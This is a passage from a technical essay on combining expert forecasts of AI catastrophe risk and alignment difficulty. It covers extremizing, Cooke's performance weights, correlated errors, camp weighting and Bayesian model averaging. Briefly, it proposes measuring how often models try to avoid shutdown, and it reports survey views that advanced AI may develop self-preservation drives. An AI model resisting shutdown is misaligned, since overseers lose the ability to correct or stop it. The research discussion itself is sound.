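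The researchers also risked overfitting, because they chose the best *a* after they knew the outcomes. Tests on Metaculus show how unstable such a choice can be. An analyst had recommended *a* = 2.5 because of the geopolitical results, but lost confidence when someone added that value to the earlier comparison on 847 questions. Extremizing by 2.5 improved the Brier score only from 0.116 to 0.115 and worsened the log score from −0.370 to −0.386. The analyst then tried 1.5 on recent questions, found that it beat the plain average, and recommended extremizing again.

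Another forecaster objected that Metaculus' forecasts had become much better calibrated. By the site's own measure, they were 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident afterwards. Unless past forecasts were perfectly calibrated, some value of *a* would have improved their scores, but that value may not help with the next question. The forecaster ran a fairer test, choosing the best *a* from the previous 100 questions and applying it to later ones. Over about 200 questions, the extremized forecasts were practically indistinguishable from the unextremized average.

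A theoretical result then gave the analyst a way to choose *a* without looking at outcomes. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) examines which amount of extremizing works best in the worst case, where the experts may know anything as long as additional experts bring diminishing returns. Some such limit is necessary. Suppose two experts each see an independent random digit, 0 or 1, and the question is whether the digits differ. Each expert can only say 50%. Together they know the answer, but no formula can recover it from their forecasts.

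In this setting, the best extremizing factor approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. Someone with all the experts' information would improve on the prior by some amount, and Neyman and Roughgarden measure the share of that improvement each method guarantees. With two experts, plain averaging guarantees 70.6% and extremizing guarantees 76.0%. With seven, they guarantee 24.8% and 31.4%.

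The analyst applied this rule to log odds and tested it on 899 Metaculus questions, giving recent forecasts more weight:

| Method | Brier score | Log score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average log odds | 0.116 | −0.370 |
| *a* = 1.55 from 50%, chosen in hindsight | 0.111 | −0.350 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, from 50% | 0.111 | −0.351 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, from 36% | 0.106 | −0.340 |

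The last row moves the starting point from 50% to 36%, the share of questions that resolved "yes". This change improved the Brier score by 0.005, as much as extremizing from 50% had. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because nobody could have known the exact share in advance. It is still good evidence that the starting point deserves as much attention as *a*.

The theorem covers averages of ordinary quantities, including probabilities, but not log odds. Applying it directly to the 22 forecasts of AI risk, which have a mean of 11.9%, shows how much it relies on a sensible prior. With a prior of 1%, multiplying the mean's distance from the prior by 1.73 gives a forecast of about 20%, but with a prior of 50% the same calculation gives −16%, which is not a valid probability.

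### When the average is too extreme

Satopää and colleagues say that superforecasters who work in teams often need little or no extremizing, because each member has already used most of what the others know. Forecasters who rated their own expertise highly also seemed to need less.

Other groups need anti-extremizing, for example because their experts are overconfident. If experts who share all their evidence report log odds twice as large as the evidence supports, *a* should be 0.5.

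Forecasts from calibrated experts can need extremizing too. Neyman cites a 2022 model by Lichtendahl and colleagues in which each expert has both shared and private information. In an invented example, two experts start by giving alignment an even chance of success. Both know of published results that are eight times as likely if alignment will succeed as if it will fail. Each has also seen a separate, unpublished result that is twice as likely if alignment will fail. Each expert's odds of success are therefore 8 to 2, or 4 to 1, so both say 80%.

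Someone with all the evidence would count the published results and each unpublished result once, for odds of 8/(2 × 2), or 2 to 1. The correct probability is therefore 67%, and *a* should again be 0.5. Extremizing would move the forecast the wrong way, even though both experts reasoned perfectly. The public evidence raised both forecasts, so their average doesn't show that each expert's private evidence lowered the odds.

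### Whether to extremize estimates of alignment difficulty

Alignment researchers share much of their evidence because they read the same papers and study many of the same models. The 22 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project also spent eight weeks exchanging arguments, which makes them more like a team of superforecasters than like strangers with independent evidence. This suggests that *a* should be close to 1.

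There are also no resolved questions about superhuman alignment from which to fit *a*. Someone could borrow a value from geopolitics or Metaculus, but the best value may have changed within a few years even on Metaculus alone, so there is little reason to expect a borrowed value to carry over to a question about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

The disputed prior is the most serious problem. Forecasters have suggested taking a prior from an earlier pooled forecast for the same question, or from well-calibrated people who know little about the subject and are told not to research it. The superforecasters' median of 1% on Carlsmith's question is a poor prior for AI risk because those forecasters had studied his argument, so their median already includes some of the evidence that a prior should leave out.

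Even a good survey of uninformed people wouldn't reveal the probabilities the experts themselves started from. Suppose a skeptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while a concerned expert's rose from 10% to 20%. Both have found evidence that the risk is higher than they thought, but extremizing their pooled forecast of 1.70% away from 50% would lower it to 0.23%, because the formula would treat their low starting points as evidence against catastrophe.

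This leaves few cases in which extremizing would help much. A large *a* makes sense when experts have different evidence, and L₀ has a clear meaning when they share a prior. Experts in the same camp are more likely to share a prior, but they also share much of their evidence and perhaps their errors. Experts in different camps may share less evidence, but their priors probably differ too.

There is still a case for extremizing slightly, because the experts' evidence surely doesn't overlap completely. A researcher who runs audits on new models sees results before publication, while a theorist may have spent years finding flaws in proposed solutions that few others have examined. Even people who read the same papers use different parts of them. Averaging therefore probably loses some information, and if the experts could agree on a prior, *a* = 1.1 would be a modest correction. It would change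 the three researchers' logarithmic pool from 35% to 34% with a prior of 50%, or to 39% with a prior of 10%. Both changes are smaller than the difference between the logarithmic pool and the linear pool's 40%.

The case against extremizing the pooled forecast is stronger. Neyman and Roughgarden found that when the prior is unknown, no method can guarantee much more than averaging does. Extremizing also assumes that the camps hold different parts of one body of evidence. If their views are incompatible and only one can be right, there are no separate parts to combine.

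Extremizing here also risks a large loss for a small gain. Lowering the pooled risk of catastrophe from 1.70% to 0.23% would improve the log score by only 0.015 if no catastrophe happened, but would worsen it by about 2.0 if one did. This can still be worthwhile for someone with strong reasons to believe the lower figure, but an extremizing factor borrowed from geopolitical questions and a starting point of 50% are not strong reasons.

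For a pool that includes both camps, *a* = 1 is the better default. An organiser who wants to extremize anyway should have the experts agree on L₀ and *a* before anyone reveals a forecast, and should publish the unextremized figure alongside the result. Asking each expert for their starting point and the evidence that moved them would also help. If the experts cite nearly the same evidence, extremizing has nothing to correct. If their starting points are as far apart as their forecasts, there is no common L₀ to move the pooled forecast away from.

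## Weighting experts by track record and independence

When experts sharply disagree, the weights in a pool can matter as much as the formula. With the skeptics at 0.12% and the concerned group at 20%, raising the concerned group's weight from a fifth to four fifths roughly quadruples the linear pool's estimate. Organisers usually weight everyone equally, but they can also give more weight to people who have been accurate before, or less to people likely to make the same mistakes as each other.

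### Cooke's classical model

The classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s, turns accuracy into weights. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Cooke describes the calculation, which has four steps:

1. **Seed questions.** The analyst collects about ten questions from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. For each question, every expert gives a median and a range that should contain the answer 90% of the time.
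2. **Statistical accuracy.** The expert's three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The score measures how well the results fit those shares.
3. **Information.** The analyst measures how narrow the expert's distributions are compared with a flat one. Doubling this score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range.
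4. **Weight.** The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the pooled forecast the best combined score on the seed questions. The pool itself is linear.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. For Expert A, the true answers fall into the four intervals 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. For Expert B, they fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 times, so six of the ten are outside B's 90% ranges. If N is the number of questions, sⱼ the share of answers in interval j and pⱼ the share that should be there, the test statistic is

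D = 2N Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ/pⱼ)

D is 0.89 for A and 15.0 for B. If an expert's probabilities were right, D would approximately follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert's accuracy score is the chance, under that distribution, of a D at least as large as the actual one, which is 83% for A and 0.18% for B. Even if B's information score were twice A's, A would get about 230 times B's weight. Any accuracy cut-off above 0.18% would exclude B.

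### Performance weights against equal weights

Only 140 of the 530 experts in Cooke's 49 panels had an accuracy score above 5%, but most panels contained one or two of them. Giving these experts more weight should help if they remain accurate on new questions.

The answers to a panel's real questions seldom become known, so researchers set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017) did this for 33 panels in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, and performance weights beat equal weights in 26. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) extended the test to 49 panels in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, and performance weights won in 42. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win in at least 42 of 49 panels about twice in ten million tries.

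Performance weights beat equal weights on a combined score, accuracy multiplied by information, because they scored higher on information. Their accuracy score on the held-out questions averaged 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so both are respectable, but performance weighting offers little to someone worried mainly about overconfidence.

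The gain in single best guesses was also modest. Averaging the experts' medians produced errors 1.65 times as large as those from performance weighting and 1.46 times as large as those from an equally weighted linear pool. The equally weighted pool's errors were therefore only about 13% larger than those from performance weighting, even though the comparison favored performance weighting by reusing the questions that had set the weights.

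Earlier tests were mixed. Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 panels, then no significant advantage in a later test of 40. These tests removed one question at a time, and Colson and Cooke object that this is biased against performance weights. Removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight, and the test then scores the pool on that question. The objection is sound, but Cooke invented the weighting method and co-wrote both of the favourable reviews.

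Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts were due to luck. They shuffled the answers to each question among a panel's members, 1,000 times per panel. If the experts were interchangeable, the real panel would look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 panels, average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Chance alone would produce two or three such panels. In about a fifth of the panels, the experts may have been interchangeable, in which case weighting them equally would lose no accuracy.

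Even when the differences are real, a dozen or so questions may be too few to measure them. A 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When the weights were set using different selections of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight had weights that ranged from 0 to 100%. Cooke and colleagues conclude that their test supports the method but can't validate any particular set of weights.

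### Seed questions for alignment

None of the 49 panels was about AI, but it isn't hard to think of seed questions for a panel on alignment. Experts could be asked in what share of test runs the next model will try to avoid being shut down, how many of 20 deliberately planted faults a team will find with interpretability tools, or how much AI assistance will improve people's accuracy at judging work they can't follow. Cooke and colleagues suggest looking for completed but unpublished experiments, and AI companies probably have many. Their employees might know the answers, though, so they could not fairly take part.

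Such questions would distinguish careful researchers from careless ones, but the camps might score about the same. Leike and Hubinger would probably give similar forecasts for next year's audits. Someone at MIRI could correctly predict good behaviour from every model until the first dangerous one, and still expect that one to cause a catastrophe.

A seed question is useful if the knowledge it tests also applies to the real question. Questions about ice melt this decade can test experts on ice melt in 2100 because the same physics governs both. Questions about today's AI models can test experts on superhuman ones only to the extent that alignment methods carry over, and the camps disagree about how far they do.

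### Accuracy on resolved AI questions

The closest thing to a scored set of AI questions comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) covers the 38 questions that had resolved. Four were about AI. Three of these were about benchmarks (MATH for competition mathematics, MMLU for exam questions across many subjects, and QuALITY for understanding long texts), and the fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

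| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did worse. How much worse depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, we could multiply the ratios between the groups' probabilities, which would give 65 to 1 in the domain experts' favor. If all four reflect a single surprise, the ratio is about 2.5 to 1. The lower ratio is closer to the truth, because language models improved faster than people expected and this affected all four outcomes.

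Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, because the domain experts did worse on green technology. For example, they expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of CO₂ directly from the air in 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. An organiser who weights people by their record on AI would therefore favour the domain experts, but using every resolved question would give the two groups about equal weight.

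The institute also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks, including those from AI. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

That result is weaker than it looks, because the accuracy scores combined AI questions with questions on climate technology and weapons. The domain experts did better on the AI questions and were also more pessimistic about AI in the long run. But this compares only two groups on four closely related outcomes, which is too little evidence for a firm conclusion.

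The choice of questions can also favour one side. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so they rewarded people who expected nothing dramatic, as skeptics of AI risk usually do. Being right about forty uneventful years is useful evidence, but we can infer little from it about whether someone would recognise an exception.

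### The LEAP panel in 2026

Better evidence may come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the general public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Some of its short-run forecasts have already been wrong in the same direction as earlier forecasts.

In late 2025, panelists predicted the best score that AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the jump was less dramatic than it seems. GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems, while earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more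 than one.

In the spring 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters predicted the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time, as measured by the research organisation METR. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

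Superforecasters no longer look like the slower group on this measure. They expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expected 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked panelists again, after nine months, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20, leaving the two groups close together. Weights based on the 2022 tournament would penalise superforecasters for a mistake that many of them seem to be correcting.

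In the LEAP survey from May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both groups thought a major harmful event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050. Misuse or an accident could cause such an event even if alignment turned out to be easy, so this result doesn't show that the groups agree about alignment. The institute hopes to identify the most accurate panelists and see what they believe about other topics.

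### From forecasting benchmarks to judging alignment

Suppose LEAP finds a group with an excellent record on benchmarks. To give its members more weight on alignment, we'd have to assume that their skill carries over to the distant future and to a different subject.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, asks whether forecasters who are well calibrated on short-run questions are also well calibrated on long-run ones, and proposes modelling how experts' accuracy changes with the length of the forecast. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

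Skill at forecasting one kind of question doesn't automatically carry over to other kinds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Estimates of alignment difficulty are usually conditional, such as the chance of catastrophe *if* developers build superhuman systems with present methods. People may handle conditional questions better than those AI systems did, but this would need to be tested.

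Forecasting benchmarks is also different from forecasting alignment. The tournament's questions were about how capable AI would become, which bears directly on when dangerous AI arrives. A forecaster who expected slow progress probably puts that date too late and so overestimates the chance that alignment will be ready in time. Correcting this mistake changes f_AI, the distribution of arrival dates, but doesn't determine how many years alignment takes. The correction might even make someone more optimistic, since better AI could help with alignment research.

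Expecting rapid AI progress is separate from expecting alignment to be hard. Leike and Hubinger both work at a company that builds frontier models, but they disagree about how hard the rest of the alignment problem is.

Skill at judging capabilities may carry over to some extent to judging alignment, because people who understand the systems well may be better at both. Grace and colleagues say their respondents have no known skill at forecasting in general, but argue that familiarity with the technology still makes them among the best placed to make an informed guess. A superforecaster who forecasts elections well but has never studied the arguments about superhuman systems lacks that advantage.

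*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) instead favored the superforecasters' estimates of biological catastrophe over the domain experts', partly because people with lower estimates were better at predicting other participants' forecasts, and partly because of "scant evidence" from track records. The later AI results don't support favoring superforecasters on AI. Predicting other people's forecasts is a useful skill, but it has little to do with predicting whether an AI system will be misaligned.

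Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but fairly ordinary short-range ones. They suggest that people search more freely for confirming evidence when no result will soon embarrass them. This could well be true, but we would see the same pattern if the worried people were right that the danger appears only once systems become superhuman, so we can't use short-run scores to decide between the two explanations.

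### Correlated errors

Accurate experts may still add little to a panel if they are wrong in the same way. Suppose each of n experts gives an estimate equal to the truth plus an error. The errors average zero and have variance σ², and any two experts' errors have correlation r. The variance of their average combines n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ² each:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²]/n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n

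The average of n\* independent experts has variance σ²/n\*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

n\* = n/[1 + (n − 1)r]

This is the same formula as γ in Satopää and colleagues' model of information overlap, with correlated errors in place of shared evidence.

Eleven experts whose errors correlate at 0.6 count as about 1.57 independent experts (11/7). Eleven more like them would raise this only to 1.62, and no number of them could raise it above 1.67 (1/0.6). If the correlation were 0.1, the original eleven would count as 5.5 independent experts.

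An expert whose errors are independent can deserve more weight than a more accurate one. Suppose an outsider joins the eleven correlated experts, with twice their error variance but errors unrelated to theirs. The weights that minimise the variance of the combined estimate are 24% for the outsider and about 7% for each of the others. Weighting by accuracy alone would give the outsider half as much weight as each of the others.

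Nobody knows r for alignment, because estimating it requires many resolved questions. Cooke and colleagues cite Wilson's analysis of older panels, in which very few experts had strongly correlated errors. I expect strongly correlated errors to be more common among alignment experts.

Experts in the same camp read the same essays, often work for the same employers and argue mostly with each other, so they can share the same mistakes. For example, if today's methods don't carry over to superhuman systems, every expert who assumed they would is wrong.

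Close agreement doesn't prove that errors are correlated, since accurate experts also agree. The formula also assumes that errors average zero across the group, so it doesn't account for a shared bias, which averaging can't remove.

### Weighting by person or by camp

If every expert gets the same weight, whoever recruits the panel largely determines the pooled estimate. Suppose each concerned expert says 20% and each skeptic says 0.12%. The table shows the pooled estimates for three possible panels of 20 people. In the column "Linear, by effective number", each camp is weighted by its effective number of experts, assuming a correlation of 0.6 within camps and none between them.

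| Panel | Linear, by person | Linear, by effective number | Linear, by camp | Logarithmic, by person | Logarithmic, by camp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 concerned, 5 skeptics | 15.0% | 10.5% | 10.1% | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| 10 of each | 10.1% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 5 concerned, 15 skeptics | 5.1% | 9.7% | 10.1% | 0.45% | 1.7% |

Changing which experts are invited triples the linear pool and raises the logarithmic pool almost fourteenfold, without any new evidence about AI. Weighting by effective number nearly removes the effect on the linear pool. If errors within each camp were perfectly correlated, each camp would count as one expert, so the result would be the same as weighting by camp. Weighting by person would be right if the errors were independent.

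Weighting by camp has a similar weakness, because someone has to decide what counts as a camp. Splitting the skeptics into those who expect AI progress to stall and those who expect alignment to be easy would leave the concerned group with a third of the weight instead of half, and lower the linear pool from 10% to about 7%. A camp of two people with fringe views would also get as much weight as a camp of two hundred researchers. Camps should at least differ in their reasons, and an organiser should define them before seeing the estimates.

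Large panels have the same problem. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) of LEAP were 97 think-tank researchers, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. That mix is sensible for questions about AI and society, but computer scientists made up less than a quarter of the experts. The mix even affects the outcome of one LEAP question, which counts AGI as having arrived once more than half the panelists agree that it exists.

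### Equal weights as a default

The usual argument for equal weights is that they are hard to abuse. An organiser who can adjust weights can favour a preferred answer, and experts may refuse to join a panel that might give them zero weight. Equal weights also need no seed questions, so an expert's weight can't swing between zero and one when somebody replaces three of those questions. An equally weighted pool can be well calibrated even when most of its members aren't. In Cooke's 49 panels, about three quarters of the experts failed the 5% accuracy test, but the equally weighted linear pool's accuracy score on held-out questions averaged 0.54.

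In the 2022 tournament, too, most of the benefit came simply from pooling forecasts. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, while the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

Cooke and colleagues reply that weighting experts equally does harm because experts differ so much. Credentials get people onto a panel, but don't show that they can judge their own uncertainty. This reply is strong where good seed questions exist, but there are few for alignment. Weighting experts by their benchmark forecasts instead would reward a skill that may have little to do with judging how difficult alignment is.

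A better objection to weighting experts equally is that each view's weight then depends on who was invited. A panel of fifteen concerned experts and five skeptics gives the concerned view three times the weight of the skeptical one, and calling this neutral hides the choice of whom to invite. Equal weights are easier to defend within a camp, where members have similar reasons and their estimates differ mostly by noise. Seed questions can also help there by showing which members give ranges that are far too narrow. Whoever combines the estimates then has to state the weight between camps as a number that readers can see and change.

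## Treating each camp as a competing model

If the members of each camp share an account of how AI development will go, organisers can average the camps' estimates, weighting each camp by the probability that its account is right instead of by how many of its members joined the panel. They can then use Bayes' rule to update the weights as evidence arrives.

Statisticians use the same method when several models could explain the same data, and call it Bayesian model averaging. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the general formulas. For a set of accounts *k* and evidence E, they become

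P(catastrophe | E) = Σ P(k | E) × P(catastrophe | k, E)

P(k | E) = P(k) × P(E | k) / Σ P(j) × P(E | j)

The upper formula averages the accounts' predictions, weighted by how probable each account is. The lower one is Bayes' rule, with *j* running over all the accounts. For AI risk, an organiser would go through four steps:

1. Sort the experts into camps by their account of the problem, and pool the estimates within each camp.
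2. Have each camp write down its probability of catastrophe, and its probabilities for some events that people will be able to observe much sooner.
3. Give each account a starting weight, so that the weights add up to 100%.
4. After each observation, multiply every weight by the probability that the account gave to what happened, and rescale the weights to 100%.

### A toy example

In this example, the risk estimates are 0.12% for the skeptics and 20% for the concerned camp, and each camp has a weight of 50%. The probabilities that the observation will occur by 2030, 10% for the skeptics and 60% for the concerned camp, are invented.

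| | Skeptics' weight | Concerned camp's weight | Risk in the mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the observation | 50% | 50% | 10.1% |
| If it occurs | 14% | 86% | 17.2% |
| If it doesn't occur | 69% | 31% | 6.2% |

If the observation occurs, the concerned camp's share is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and the skeptics' is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaling gives the concerned camp 0.30/0.35, or 86%. If it doesn't occur, the shares are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and rescaling gives the concerned camp 0.20/0.65, or 31%.

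The risk rises by 7.1 percentage points if the observation occurs and falls by 3.8 if it doesn't. Before 2030, the mixture gives the observation a 35% chance, so the expected risk is 0.35 × 17.2% + 0.65 × 6.2% = 10.1%, the same as the starting figure. Someone who expects the evidence to raise the figure on average should therefore have started with a higher one.

The example assumes that each camp's own risk estimate stays fixed, so the observation only helps to show which camp is right. In practice the camps would probably revise their estimates. Suppose the concerned camp would move to 25% if the observation occurs and 12.5% if it doesn't, while the skeptics would move to 0.3% or 0.1%. Weighted by each camp's probability of the observation, these figures average to the original 20% and 0.12%, as they must. The mixture would then rise to 21.5% or fall to 3.9%, a much wider range than with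 fixed estimates.

The update also ties each camp's weight to its log score. If the observation occurs, the concerned camp scores ln 0.6 = −0.51 and the skeptics score ln 0.1 = −2.30. The log odds of the concerned camp's weight then rise by the difference, 1.79. A camp that wants to keep its weight high therefore does best, on average, by reporting the probabilities it believes.

Three such observations would multiply the odds in the concerned camp's favour by 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 if they were independent under each account. If they all reflect a single surprise, as the 2022 tournament's four AI results probably did, the factor should be much smaller. The camps should therefore give joint probabilities for related events.

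### A linear pool with changing weights

The mixture is a linear pool. It takes the same weighted average of probabilities and gives the same 10.1% before any evidence comes in. But each weight is now the probability that a camp's model is correct, so Bayes' rule determines how the weights should change. The linear pool's result depended on whether evidence arrived before or after pooling because its weights were kept fixed.

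These weights also differ from Cooke's performance weights, which are higher for people who judge their own uncertainty well. A forecaster can be good or bad at that whether or not their camp's account is right.

An account's weight can vary by question. *Local Prediction Pools* (2021) lets the weights in a linear pool depend on the conditions at the time of the forecast. For alignment, the condition could be the system's capability. Someone might give the optimists' account a weight of 80% for systems slightly better than today's and 40% for superintelligence, because present methods could keep working for a while and then fail.

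### Logarithmic within a camp, linear between camps

For estimates in years, the best approach was to average the estimates within each camp to reduce noise, then combine the camps with a linear pool. A similar approach works for probabilities, using a logarithmic pool within each camp and a linear pool between camps.

Members of a camp usually share a lot of evidence, whereas extremizing their pool would make sense if their evidence were mostly separate. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019) show in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that shared evidence weakens the case for extremizing and can reverse it. An ordinary logarithmic pool, with weights that add up to 1, is therefore a sensible default within a camp.

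Because that pool is externally Bayesian, it also lets an organiser treat a whole camp as one forecaster. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) cites a proof that no other rules in a broad class of pooling rules are externally Bayesian.

Suppose the concerned camp has two members, who put the probability of catastrophe at 10% and 36%. Their odds are 1 to 9 and 9 to 16, and the logarithmic pool is 1 to 4, or 20%. Both think a certain finding is 90% likely if a catastrophe is coming and 30% likely if it isn't. If the finding is made, each member's odds triple, and their new estimates pool to 42.9%. Tripling the odds of the pooled 20% also gives 42.9%.

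The skeptics start with a 0.12% chance of catastrophe. They put the chance of the same finding at 30% if a catastrophe is coming and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate rises to 0.36%. The concerned camp had given the finding a 42% chance overall (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), and the skeptics had given it about 10%. The concerned camp's weight therefore rises from 50% to 81%, and the mixture's estimate becomes 34.7%. Applying Bayes' rule to the original mixture as a whole also gives 34.7%, so the two methods agree.

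This only works if the organiser calculates the camp's 42% from its pooled estimate of 20%. The two members would individually put the chance of the finding at 36% and 51.6%, which average 43.8%. Using that average would make the result depend slightly on the order of the steps.

### Sorting experts by their reasons

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025; revised September 2026) is the most detailed attempt to map the reasons behind the dispute. It analyses nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which consists of long interviews, many of them with AI researchers and executives. Two language models independently extracted each guest's arguments about AI's risks and effects, and a third compared the results with the source and decided the final version. Two doctoral students later checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

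The models broke each argument into premises of five types: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral conclusions. They then compared the optimistic and pessimistic arguments in pairs, looking for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
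| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the rest. The two sides mention current facts more than anything else but seldom disagree about them. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what today's systems can do. They disagree about whether capabilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether society could recover from a failure.

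Koçak and colleagues summarise the dispute as design versus emergence. Optimists see AI as something its makers can anticipate and control, while pessimists see it as a process whose abilities and failures people can't fully foresee. The abstract of an earlier version of *Why They Disagree* describes the dispute as a disagreement about how limited human rationality is.

These two positions look like a promising pair of models for a mixture, which requires accounts that can't both be right. On existential risk, 82% of the optimist-pessimist pairs had contradictory conclusions, compared with 37% on AI's effect on jobs and 26% on its effect on human relationships. It also helps that few of the disputes were about values, because no observation could settle those.

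But "design" and "emergence" are too broad to supply probabilities. The study found 70 causal mechanisms behind the arguments on existential risk, and mechanisms on the same side can lead to very different forecasts. Some optimists see no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Others think a designed system would have no motive to harm anyone because it would lack the drives that evolution gave living things. Rapid progress would be strong evidence against the first view but hardly any against the second.

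Suppose the skeptics' 50% is split equally between these two views. Rapid progress has a 10% chance under the stall view and a 60% chance under both the no-drives view and the concerned camp's view. If rapid progress occurs, the probability of the stall view falls from 25% to 5%, that of the no-drives view rises from 25% to 32%, and that of the concerned camp's view rises from 50% to 63%. An organiser who assumed that every skeptic expected a stall would have given the concerned camp's view 86%. Sorting views by mechanism prevents this mistake, so the study's long lists are more useful here than its single axis.

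The lists still lack the numbers that a mixture needs. A mechanism such as "technology outpaces human oversight" comes with no probability of catastrophe or of any event that would precede it. The number of speakers who made an argument can't serve as its weight either. Twelve said that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, and ten said that there was no near-term path to superintelligence, but these counts mostly reflect whom the podcast invited. Koçak and colleagues only describe what people said in public, and don't judge whether the arguments are sound or match the speakers' private reasons.

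### Sorting experts by their answers

An organiser could instead look for answers that tend to go together. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning, which found two clusters of beliefs. In the cluster it calls "AI as a controllable tool", people who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs". In the other, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people who thought that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation also tended to be concerned about catastrophe.

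The clusters fit well with design and emergence, which is some evidence that both studies found something real. But the clusters don't show that experts fall into two camps. Field linked two statements if their answers had a correlation of at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one answer explains only about 6% of the variation in the other. Such correlations would also appear if experts were spread evenly from relaxed to worried. If there were two camps, experts' overall scores would have two peaks, with few experts in between.

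The sample is another weakness. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and about 9% of the respondents were safety researchers. Most of the others barely knew the safety literature. For example, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. Some people in the "tool" cluster may therefore have no settled account of alignment.

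Grouping researchers by the community they work in can also confuse different goals with different predictions. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that the phrase covers several distinct goals, and points to evidence that researchers cluster socially around them. A group found this way may have its own idea of what to align, and to what, without predicting anything different about the world. A forecaster would then need to ask its members a separate question instead of weighting the group as a competing model.

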